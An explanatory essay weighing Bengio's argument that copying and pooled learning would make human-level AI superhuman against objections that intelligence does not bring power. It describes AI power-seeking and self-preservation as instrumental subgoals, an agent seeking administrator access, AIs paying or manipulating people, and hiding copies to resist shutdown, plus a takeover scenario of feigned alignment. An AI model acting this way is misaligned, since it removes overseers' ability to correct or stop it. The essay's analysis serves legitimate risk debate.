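# Would digital advantages make human-level AI dominant? Bengio's argument and the objection that intelligence is not power

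## Bengio's argument that human-level machines would surpass humans

Human-level AI means a machine that can learn and perform intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence means a machine, or a group of machines working together, that is smarter than humans in every area. One argument holds that the gap between the two is small, because a machine that learned as well as a person would still be a computer, and computers can do things that brains can't. They can copy themselves exactly, merge what the copies learn, and read more than anyone could in a lifetime. A computer's digital advantages are the abilities like these that it has over a brain that learns equally well.

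Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argued that human-level machines would surpass humans in his essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, dated 22 May 2023. The essay bears on two easily confused questions: whether such a machine would think better than people, and whether it would have power, meaning the ability to change the world as one wants, including against opposition. A machine would be dominant if it had enough power to prevail over organised human resistance. Most of Bengio's explicit reasoning concerns the first question.

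### The hypotheses and the claims

Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence is possible, because brains are biological machines. Bengio reports a general scientific consensus on this and says a dissenter would have to believe either that human intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that computational functionalism is false. Computational functionalism is the view that intelligence consists of causal relations and computations, whatever material carries them out. Someone who rejects it could hold that no program on a chip will ever really think. That matters less for what machines could do, because a machine that performs every intellectual task a person can perform is human-level by the definition above, whether or not philosophers call it thinking.

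Bengio's argument depends mostly on Hypothesis 2, which says that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally become more intelligent than humans because of the technology it runs on. He gives two reasons. An AI can copy itself onto as many other computers as it can access and collect what all the copies experience. And with large memory and high bandwidth (the amount of information that can pass between two minds or machines per second), it can read the whole internet fairly quickly. Bengio also briefly mentions that machines might do some tasks faster than humans can, but he offers no separate argument for this.

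Hypothesis 1 concerns what is possible in principle, but when Bengio uses it to support Hypothesis 2, it becomes the condition that we understand the principles behind human-level learning, which is much harder to meet. The argument is therefore best read as a conditional: once somebody knows how to build a machine that learns like a person, they can more or less build one that outthinks people too. When that might happen is a separate question.

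Bengio then defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large share of humanity. Claim 1 is that, given both hypotheses, somebody could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals, which may be subgoals it sets itself to complete a task people gave it. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, already produces goal-directed systems of some ability. Claim 2 is that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Claim 3, which follows from the first two, is that people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence.

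Bengio says only that harm "could" follow, and he grants the objection that it need not. He answers that nobody yet knows how to align such systems well enough with human values, and that a difference in power between the AI and humans might amplify even a slight misalignment.

### How copies learn together

The part about clones describes an ordinary way of training a large neural network. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron acts on the next. A copy is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as all the others. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, describes the procedure in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview transcript. Each copy gets different data and computes how its weights should change to learn from them. The copies then share their proposed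 changes, and every copy applies the average, so they are identical again before the next batch of data.

Take a single weight that stands at 0.50 in three copies. One copy's data call for raising it by 0.04, another's for lowering it by 0.01, and the last one's for raising it by 0.03. The average change is +0.02, so all three copies go on with 0.52. For N copies the rule is:

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) / N

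A network with a trillion weights does this repeatedly for every weight, and each copy ends up with traces of data that only the others saw. As evidence that the method works, Bengio points to research on federated learning, in which separate devices train on their own data and send back only the changes, and to research on splitting one network's training across many machines.

Averaging works only because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. No two brains are wired alike, so their connections can't be averaged in this way. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls brain-like computation "mortal" because the knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and dies with it, whereas a digital model survives as long as someone keeps the weights. A teacher can pass on knowledge held in a brain only by getting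 a pupil to imitate the teacher's outputs, which is slow.

In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio added a comparison, which he credited to Hinton, of how fast computers and people can share information. Computers can exchange trillions of parameters, while people exchange a few bits per second through language. In Hinton's own example, copies of a model exchange about a trillion bits in one round. A person communicating ten bits per second would need more than three thousand years to communicate that much.

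This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because a bit of weight change is not a bit of useful knowledge. Most of the trillion adjustments are tiny and many cancel out, whereas "the bridge is out" takes a second to say and can save a life, because speaker and listener already share so much context. Hinton's figures suggest a similar gap. According to the abstract of his June 2025 talk, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, while chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. These numbers are loose, but an advantage in sharing information clearly does not produce an equal advantage in knowledge.

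Adding copies also helps less and less. If each copy's proposed change is the right change plus some random error, averaging N of them shrinks the error by a factor of the square root of N. A hundred copies cut the error tenfold, and it takes ten thousand to cut it a hundredfold. The returns diminish more slowly if the copies read different data, since a copy that reads chemistry learns things that a copy reading law does not. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from copy to copy. Human experts have different upbringings, which should make their errors vary more, whereas copies with the same weights and design tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. A million copies that agree may therefore be hardly better evidence than one.

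The bigger limitation is that all of this happens in training. Once a company deploys a model as a chatbot or an agent (an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor), its weights normally stay fixed. If one copy discovers a trick while sorting a customer's files, the other copies don't automatically learn it. The copy can write the trick down for the others to read, but that is again communication through language, only faster. The company can also collect records of the work and train the next version on them.

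The strong form of Hypothesis 2 also requires copies that pool their experience while working in the world. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI still treated this as hypothetical, reasoning in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that if millions of deployed AI workers could learn on the job and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. In late 2026, the leading models still come out as numbered releases, which is roughly what one would expect if pooling happens between versions and not during use. Bengio is right that the method works, but the evidence comes from training, and pooling among working copies remains mostly a prospect.

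### How many copies there could be

Copies that learn nothing from one another can still do a great deal of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out an example in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. It rests on the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it for a while. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained it has the hardware for 10³⁰ operations and could use the same hardware to run copies:

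10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copies, each working for a year. Karnofsky compares that with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion and adds that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

Both inputs are illustrative. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates computing needs by analogy with biology, and chose values to fit an arrival around 2036. The number of copies depends directly on these inputs. If each copy needs ten times as much computing to run, there are 30 million. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity for running models in autumn 2025 at around 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take about 270 years. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, that hardware could have run a little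 over a million copies.

Epoch's own estimate starts instead from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By its count, OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion of them a day. If a person thinks through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that output matches 80 million workers. If the comparison is based on the number of tokens GPT-5 uses for software tasks that take people a known amount of time, the output matches between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could already do.

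A year later the estimates had grown. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, since this component limits the production of AI chips. They estimated that the resulting hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or billions using cheaper ones. The summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. Much of this hardware was not yet running in late 2026, and slow data centre construction could delay it. The number of agents also depends on more than chip supply. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for running agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of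 millions is now close to a forecast based on hardware supply, though the agents in that forecast need not match a capable person at everything.

### What Bengio concedes, and how the argument has changed

Bengio grants that brains have some advantages too. Evolution gave them inductive biases, built-in leanings in their architecture and way of learning that help them draw the right lessons from few examples, and current AI lacks some of these. Brains also use far less power. Bengio puts a human brain at about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 processors, of the kind that trained the language models of 2023, at around a million watts. The comparison is imperfect, since a trained model goes on to serve millions of people. Bengio also argues that energy use gives engineers an advantage, because evolution had to search for good designs within a tight energy limit that engineers don't face.

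Neither concession directly weakens Hypothesis 2, because the hypothesis assumes a machine that already learns as well as a human. The concessions affect how hard such a machine is to build and how much each copy costs to run. They also explain why digital advantages had not made AI smarter than humans by 2023. ChatGPT had been trained in parallel on a huge share of the internet, but Bengio likened it to a savant that has more facts than any of us without being smarter than us. The digital advantages amplify whatever learning ability a machine has. If it needs thousands of times more examples than a person to learn the same thing, much of its extra reading goes toward matching what the person learns from far less.

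By 2024 Bengio rested part of his argument on AI's ability to do AI research. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that AI could become dangerous without having all human abilities, and that matching the best human AI researchers would be enough. One trained model would then run as hundreds of thousands of instances that work without a break, and this enlarged workforce might get from human-level AI to superintelligence within months.

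This version of the argument depends less on pooled learning and more on the assumption that adding researchers speeds up research, which may not hold. Phil Trammell argued in July 2026, in a report that Epoch AI summarises, that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress might reach a limit set by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes similar advantages in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it. He also estimates the speed advantage, which Bengio left undeveloped. Amodei writes that such a model could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or slow software might slow it down.

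### From thinking to power

Even if Hypothesis 2 is true, it is only about cognition, meaning who would understand more and solve harder problems. To become dominant, a machine would also have to carry out its plans while people tried to stop it. For that it would need to acquire resources, meaning money, computing power, access, allies or physical means. Bengio discusses this step only briefly in the 2023 essay. He supports Claim 2 by saying that a system smarter than all humans, including in emotional intelligence, could cause a catastrophe if its goals did not rule one out. He mentions hacking and manipulating people through language as ways it could do so, each in a sentence or two.

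In the FAQ Bengio separates the questions more clearly. There an AI is "superhuman" if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" only if it would also be a serious threat to humanity given harmful goals. He invites experts to estimate four probabilities and combine them:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. B is that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and C is that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences protect us even so. Hypothesis 2 mainly affects P(A). Sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubt that superior thinking would bring power over the world, are in effect arguing for a high P(D).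 The risk depends heavily on P(D). With illustrative values of 0.5 for P(A) and 80% for the chance of B or C, the risk is 36% if P(D) is 0.1 and 4% if P(D) is 0.9.

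## The objection that intelligence is not power, and the replies

"Intelligence is not power" is a label for several separate objections, not a quotation from Pinker or Mitchell. Pinker made his case in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Popular Science published a version as *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote five years before Bengio's essay, so he was answering the general idea of an AI takeover and doesn't discuss copies that pool what they learn. Mitchell debated Bengio at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. She and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, while Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark defended it. Rudyard Griffiths (2023) interviewed all four beforehand.

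### Whether a machine would want power

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he argues that the goal must come from something other than intelligence. Humans both reason and want to beat rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both traits. A designed machine need not have that desire. It could as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

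LeCun made a similar point to Griffiths about apes. Chimpanzees and baboons live in hierarchies, he said, while orangutans have no wish to dominate anybody, and engineers can build machines without that wish too. He added that the smartest humans are generally not the ones who want to lead. This remark about ambition leaves open how far a very intelligent person who did want power would get.

Mitchell doubts that current AI systems want anything. In 2023 she called them tools with no agency or desires, and in her 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, she writes that a language model has no self-generated desires or motivations. She told Riley in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026) that she also objects to people calling AI systems devious or scheming, because politicians believe such language and base policy on it.

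Bengio replies that an AI could seek power without any drive to dominate. He argues that an agent will usually do better at whatever it is trying to do if it keeps running and has more control over its surroundings, so self-preservation and power are useful subgoals for almost any goal. By Pinker's definition, an intelligent machine would be good at finding such means. For example, an agent with the job of keeping a website online could work out that administrator access would help.

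But an agent may not use every means that would help it. Most people can see that stealing would help them pay the rent, yet they don't steal. A machine could have similar limits if its makers knew how to instil them. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring ambition, but this doesn't show that a goal-directed machine wouldn't seek power.

Pinker expects the makers to succeed. He considers the familiar stories self-refuting, such as the one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. They assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that an AI able to rewire brains would misread a simple instruction. Pinker thinks intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means. Bengio answers that a machine may understand what we want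 and still not do it. He compares the problem to writing laws, where corporations keep finding loopholes. A company's lawyers can exploit a loophole even when they know exactly what the legislature intended.

Someone could also give a machine a harmful goal on purpose. Mitchell told Griffiths that this was the only plausible scenario her opponents raised, although she doubted that AI would give such a person a uniquely powerful weapon.

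### Whether better thinking is enough

Pinker next objects that intelligence is a set of skills rather than an all-purpose ability. In the Popular Science version, he describes it as a collection of gadgets, each with the knowledge needed for some kind of problem, and calls it nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence.

Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He also repeated his argument that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

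Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument needs only ordinary comparisons of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

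This is compatible with Mitchell's claim that a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, whereas AI abilities are "jagged". Newer models can be better than older ones at nearly everything, as Alexander finds, even if each model still has odd gaps between tasks. One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are a bit small. The total is 190, because the small ones still count, but researchers at Apple found in 2025 that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse.

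Gaps in an AI's abilities matter more in a takeover than in homework, because a long plan gives it more chances to fail. A plan with 50 steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds only about 8% of the time if a single failure ruins it. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again would do much better, unless the first mistake alerts people. Bengio replies that a machine doesn't have to be good at everything, since one that had mastered language but was very bad at robotics could still do great harm through the people it talked to.

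Some of what Pinker said about AI in 2018 is out of date. He knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and thought one would make little commercial sense. In November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that recursively improves itself. The statement attributes to Anthropic the warning that such AI could escape human control, so his signature doesn't show that he shares that concern. He also called each AI system an idiot savant with little ability to solve problems it wasn't set up to solve. A single language model now writes code, poems and essays. Mitchell, who is no AI enthusiast, lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Alexander says that an internal OpenAI model has also solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the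 equations of fluid flow.

Pinker's best argument against Bengio's version is about knowledge, and these advances don't refute it. Pinker writes that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, so neither faster computing nor reading the whole internet will produce it. Mathematics is the main exception, because proofs don't require experiments, but medicine is more typical. If a trial has to follow patients for two years, a million copies of the best medical mind can't finish it in a week, though they might choose a better drug to test.

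How much this protects people depends on what a machine would need to learn. Some useful knowledge is easy to test. For example, an agent looking for a flaw in a program can privately attack its own copy thousands of times. Nobody can rehearse the overthrow of a government this way, so a plan for one would rest on guesses about how millions of people would react. But humans would be guessing too, and although Pinker argues against an omniscient machine, Bengio's argument requires only that the machine know more than its opponents.

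### Whether a machine could act without people's help

Pinker argues that even if the machine does know more, it would be helpless without human cooperation, like a brain in a vat. He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent AI instantly designs a faster processor but somebody still has to manufacture it. Chip factories need enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, and sealed rooms with airlocks and filters. It takes time to acquire, transport, build and test all this.

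Naam was arguing against runaway self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, within hours or days. His example works well against any version that needs new hardware in every round, but less well against one that improves the software on existing chips. It also doesn't establish Pinker's broader claim. An AI that needed more computing power could rent computers, as ordinary customers do, rather than build a factory, if it had money and nobody stopped it.

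Bengio's answer to the question of resources is roughly that an AI could pay people to act for it, or form emotional bonds with them and influence them. He adds that some people strongly believe conspiracy theories on little evidence, and that organised criminals would probably do well-paid jobs without knowing that an AI was paying. He thinks keeping an AI off the internet helps only partly, because its operators still have to talk to it and it could influence them.

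The reply is convincing as long as nobody knows what the machine is doing. A supplier has no reason to refuse an order that looks normal. But once people know who the customer is, they can freeze its accounts, stop deliveries and arrest its helpers. Everyone it hires is also a possible witness. A machine could therefore achieve a lot in secret through persuasion and payment, but in an open conflict it would need allies who stayed loyal or physical means of its own.

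In 2023 many people believed that GPT-4 had hired a worker on the site TaskRabbit and persuaded them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell investigated and told Griffiths that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even access the web. A person had prompted it, suggested using a TaskRabbit worker, and typed everything in, so the story isn't evidence that GPT-4 could act alone. Her correction applies less to later agents, because companies give them browsers and other tools so that nobody has to do the typing.

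In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its environment, and they don't expect capability to lead to power by itself. People decide what a system may control, and they would normally want to see it work reliably in minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the machine Bengio describes that manipulates people is less of a threat. Their prediction doesn't reduce the threat from a machine that pays people, because a contractor who takes a well-paid job is acting in his own interests.

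Tegmark told Griffiths that people might hand over power to AI themselves, because companies that keep human workers and chief executives would lose to companies that replace them with AI, and armies with human generals would lose to armies with AI ones. When Griffiths put a similar scenario to Mitchell, she said she saw no evidence that AI would soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. Her answer was a forecast about capability, so it becomes less reassuring as AI grows more capable. A stronger answer to Tegmark would be that companies and armies can delegate a great deal to AI and still keep the means to take back control.

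The same issue determines how to read the takeover scenario that Pinker (2026) uses as an example of AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The scenario comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, covers prairies and icecaps with factories, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. But the AI in it can act in the world because people cooperate with it. It gets their cooperation by being useful, and it turns on them only when it no longer needs them.

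Pinker says that a misbehaving AI could be disabled, as Dave disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If somebody imagines a computer that can't be stopped this way, he says, the solution is not to build it. LeCun likewise pointed out that people had dropped nuclear-powered cars and rockets as too dangerous. Bengio is less confident that people will hold back, because they can be greedy, malicious or wrong about what is safe. In 1945, physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

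He also lists reasons why unplugging a dangerous AI might be difficult. It could gain power quickly, or so quietly that nobody noticed. It could have copies elsewhere, and people who had come to depend on its services might resist switching it off. Unlike HAL, which is one computer on one spaceship, an AI with several copies would keep running after one in a rented data centre was switched off. Investigators would have to find every copy to stop it.

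### One society against many copies

Mitchell, who studies complex systems, said in the interview with Griffiths that such systems can be fragile but are also resilient. Society's institutions and technologies, she said, form layers that protect it against sudden shocks. A forged payment order, for instance, has to get past the bank's software, its staff, the account holder and eventually the police. Bengio worries that these defences developed against human offenders and that nobody knows how well they would hold against a stronger intelligence.

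The sceptics' examples mostly feature a single clever mind, and a single mind probably would be weak. Bengio's argument instead implies a contest with a very large population of copies, which could try many banks at once and share whatever worked. Trying many banks and sharing results helps most against defences that fail independently, and less if the first failed attempts lead every bank to change its procedures.

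Mitchell also told Riley, though she wasn't discussing takeovers, that human intelligence isn't very general, and that what generality we have comes more from living in a society than from our individual minds. If she is right, we learn little about power by comparing one machine with one person. A million copies of the machine might work together as a society, but they would start without the courts, property and armed forces that human societies have, and would have to take these over or build substitutes.

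The copies would also need to share an aim. Identical weights don't guarantee this, because a model's aims in a given task depend partly on its instructions. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, the two copies work against each other. Copies that each aimed to keep themselves running could also come into conflict if there weren't enough computers for all of them. But an aim that training has built into the weights would be present in every copy, and copies that recognised it in one another might cooperate more easily than human conspirators, who have to worry about betrayal.

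LeCun responds to the danger from bad actors by arguing that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. His example was social media companies, which rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. This argument is one of the strongest on the sceptical side because defenders have the digital advantages too. They can also copy their AI, and they can run it openly on the biggest computers in the world.

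Bengio accepts part of the objection. He agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence would help to counter a rogue one, and he suggests using them to detect new pathogens and defend computer networks. But the defenders would need AI they could trust, and he says nobody yet knows how to make it. Diversity matters because copies of the rogue AI's model might share the fault that made it dangerous, and adding more copies would then add little protection.

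Bengio worries most that someone will find a better algorithm, run it on the huge computers that already exist, and get a system far more capable than all the others. LeCun doesn't expect this to happen. He told Griffiths that AI will get smarter step by step, in systems that engineers can switch off. If he is right, defenders will be nearly as capable as each new system, but in Bengio's scenario they would be outmatched for a time. How much that matters depends on how long the lead lasts and how much a machine could do before it ends, given that the slow physical work in Naam's example would take up some of that time.

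### How much each objection changes the risk

Bengio's formula makes it possible to compare the objections. For illustration, let P(A), the chance of an affordable superhuman AI, be 0.5. Let P(B), the chance of a deliberately catastrophic goal, be 0.9, and P(C), the chance of dangerous misalignment, be 0.8. The chance of B or C is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and the result depends on P(D), the chance that existing defences hold:

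- If P(D) is 0.5, the risk is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 24.5%.
- If P(D) is 0.95, the risk is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 2.45%.

If Pinker and LeCun are completely right about motives, and no AI ever becomes dangerous unless someone intends it, P(C) falls to zero. But with P(D) at 0.5, the risk falls only from 24.5% to 22.5%, because B is still so likely. The argument about motives would matter much more to someone who thought B unlikely. For everyone else, the dispute is mainly about P(D), and the arguments about factories, resilience and the defenders' AI are all relevant to it.

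The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably aren't, since a society careless enough to allow one would tend to allow the other. This hardly matters with these inputs, because the chance of at least one must be between 0.9 and 1, which puts the risk between 22.5% and 25% when P(D) is 0.5. It matters more with lower inputs. If B and C each had a probability of 0.3, the chance of at least one could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

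A bigger difficulty is that P(D) has to cover every attempt. If defences had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, they would have only about a 36% chance of stopping twenty in a row. That calculation assumes that nobody learns from earlier attempts, but people usually strengthen their defences after a failed attack. P(D) could stay high if the early attempts came from systems weak enough to fail and people noticed them in time to respond. It would be much lower if the first serious attempt came from a system far ahead of anything the defenders had seen.

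## What people, species and companies show about intelligence and power

No one can observe a superintelligence yet, but there are already cases in which one side thinks better than the other. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) discusses many of them. Katja Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop. She considers catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see why it would be overwhelmingly likely, partly because the cleverer side often doesn't end up in charge.

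### What intelligence is worth to a person

Grace estimates that people with an IQ of 130, a score only about 2% of people reach, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The same figures appear in *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), an Ohio State University press release about research by Jay Zagorsky. He studied 7,403 Americans in their forties and found that each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, which over 30 points gives Grace's range. He found no strong link between IQ and total wealth. The wealth result may matter more for questions about power, because buying influence takes savings as well as a good salary.

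Larger studies also find a real but modest link. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that found a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and income across 31 studies and 58,758 people. This means that only 4% of the variation in income goes along with intelligence (the square of the correlation). The correlations were higher for occupation (0.43) and education (0.56). Strenze also lists other researchers' results for outcomes closer to power. The correlation was 0.25 for becoming the leader of a group and 0.07 for success in negotiations, though the negotiation studies covered only 862 people.

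Swedish military records give better evidence about people who hold power, because the military used to test nearly every man at about 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the scores of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them had become chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of men on cognitive ability and higher than 92% on a psychologist's assessment of traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. An extra centimetre of height improved a man's chances of becoming a chief executive about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, but the three measures together explained only about a tenth of that premium.

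*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests. The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and the average member of parliament 0.84. Grace describes elected representatives as only slightly smarter than other people, but this understates the difference, since the average member of parliament scored higher than about 80% of men. But doctors scored higher on average than any group of politicians or chief executives. Academic economists and political scientists came next, and they had some of the lowest scores for leadership.

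This fits LeCun's remark that the smartest people generally aren't the ones who want to lead, and it complicates Grace's use of the data. A brilliant surgeon who never runs for office weakens the correlation between intelligence and political power, but that doesn't mean his intelligence would have been useless in politics. Among men who entered politics, Dal Bó and colleagues found that average scores rose at every step from unelected candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. A machine that sought power as a means to its goals would be more like these candidates than like the surgeon.

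Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability stops rising above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners even scored slightly lower than the men just below them. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found no such plateau in similar Finnish records, where ability rises faster towards the top, and Terviö couldn't explain the difference. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the Finnish pattern in Norway too. Even in Finland, though, the average cognitive score of the top 1% of earners was only at the 80th percentile, so the best-paid men were clearly brighter than average, but most weren't the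 brightest in the country.

### The range of human ability

Someone could reply that all these people have nearly the same brain, so even a huge effect of intelligence would hardly show up among them. Grace answers with chess. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

With an Elo difference of 400, the stronger player should take about 91% of the points. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst players at about 2,000, at which the weaker one would take about one point in 100,000 games. The difference between an amateur and someone who moves at random is maybe 400 to 2,800, so the human range covers a large part of the scale from random play to the best players.

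Computers also took a long time to cross the human range in chess. They played like human amateurs in the 1950s and reached world champion level in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years from beginner to superhuman level. The time varied a great deal for other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) lists over 30 years for Go, but only three for image classification to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

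Chess is weaker evidence about intelligence than it looks, because much of the gap between a grandmaster and a beginner comes from years of practice. People can differ widely in chess skill while differing little in general ability. Chess also shows how decisive better thinking can be, since a player rated 2,000 points above their opponent wins practically every game.

But chess players start with equal pieces, while people competing for power start with unequal resources. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy help people gain power, and Grace knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh a disadvantage in everything else. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will still beat most beginners, but can't win with only a king.

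Even if the human range is wide, the data on salaries and elections come from people who each had one body and one career, and who sold their work in the same markets and lived under the same laws as everyone else. We can use the Swedish records to estimate how much extra intelligence helps a person within human society, but not how a million fast copies of one person would do, because nobody has ever been in that position. We also can't simply extend the trend to an IQ of 1,000, because an IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people and a score that high has no meaning.

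### How humans became powerful

Introductions to AI risk often begin by arguing that humans triumphed over other animals because they were more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would triumph over humans. Grace's better objection is that humans didn't get their power from individual intelligence. She also points out that elephants don't rule over gnats, but this shows little, since elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything.

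Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice might spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics and drinks from overseas. Bob benefits from what many earlier people discovered and passed on. He can also coordinate with strangers through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice could at most hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace cites Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* as the standard reference for this view, though she says she hasn't read it.

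The example is persuasive, but intelligence is still part of the explanation. A chimpanzee in Bob's living room couldn't order the drinks. Humans accumulated knowledge because they could learn from one another well enough to keep it, which is also a mental ability. Grace allows that some of the small differences between humans and other primates might help with communication. If so, a modest improvement in sharing knowledge once led to an enormous difference in power, and Bengio says sharing is where computers are strongest.

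Grace's argument works well against the idea that one brilliant machine would take over. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace writes that anyone who expects a machine only somewhat smarter than a person to build even better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

She makes an exception for work that depends on the single best mind. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but none can solve a problem of difficulty ten. Humanity can't solve it by combining their efforts, so the first machine that can has overtaken everyone at once. AI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which Alexander mentions, looks like such a case.

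For other work, copying could supply the missing factor of a hundred thousand. The tens to hundreds of millions of agents that Li and Bye forecast would be enough to do the thinking for at least a hundred Manhattan Projects, though somebody would still have to build the plants. Grace accepts that AI systems could together outdo a large number of people. Her best guess is that AI would easily beat humans at extracting what society knows and at coordinating, which would put it in an even better position than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. But she notes that some knowledge isn't on the internet. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory contains know-how that even its owner may be unable to write down.

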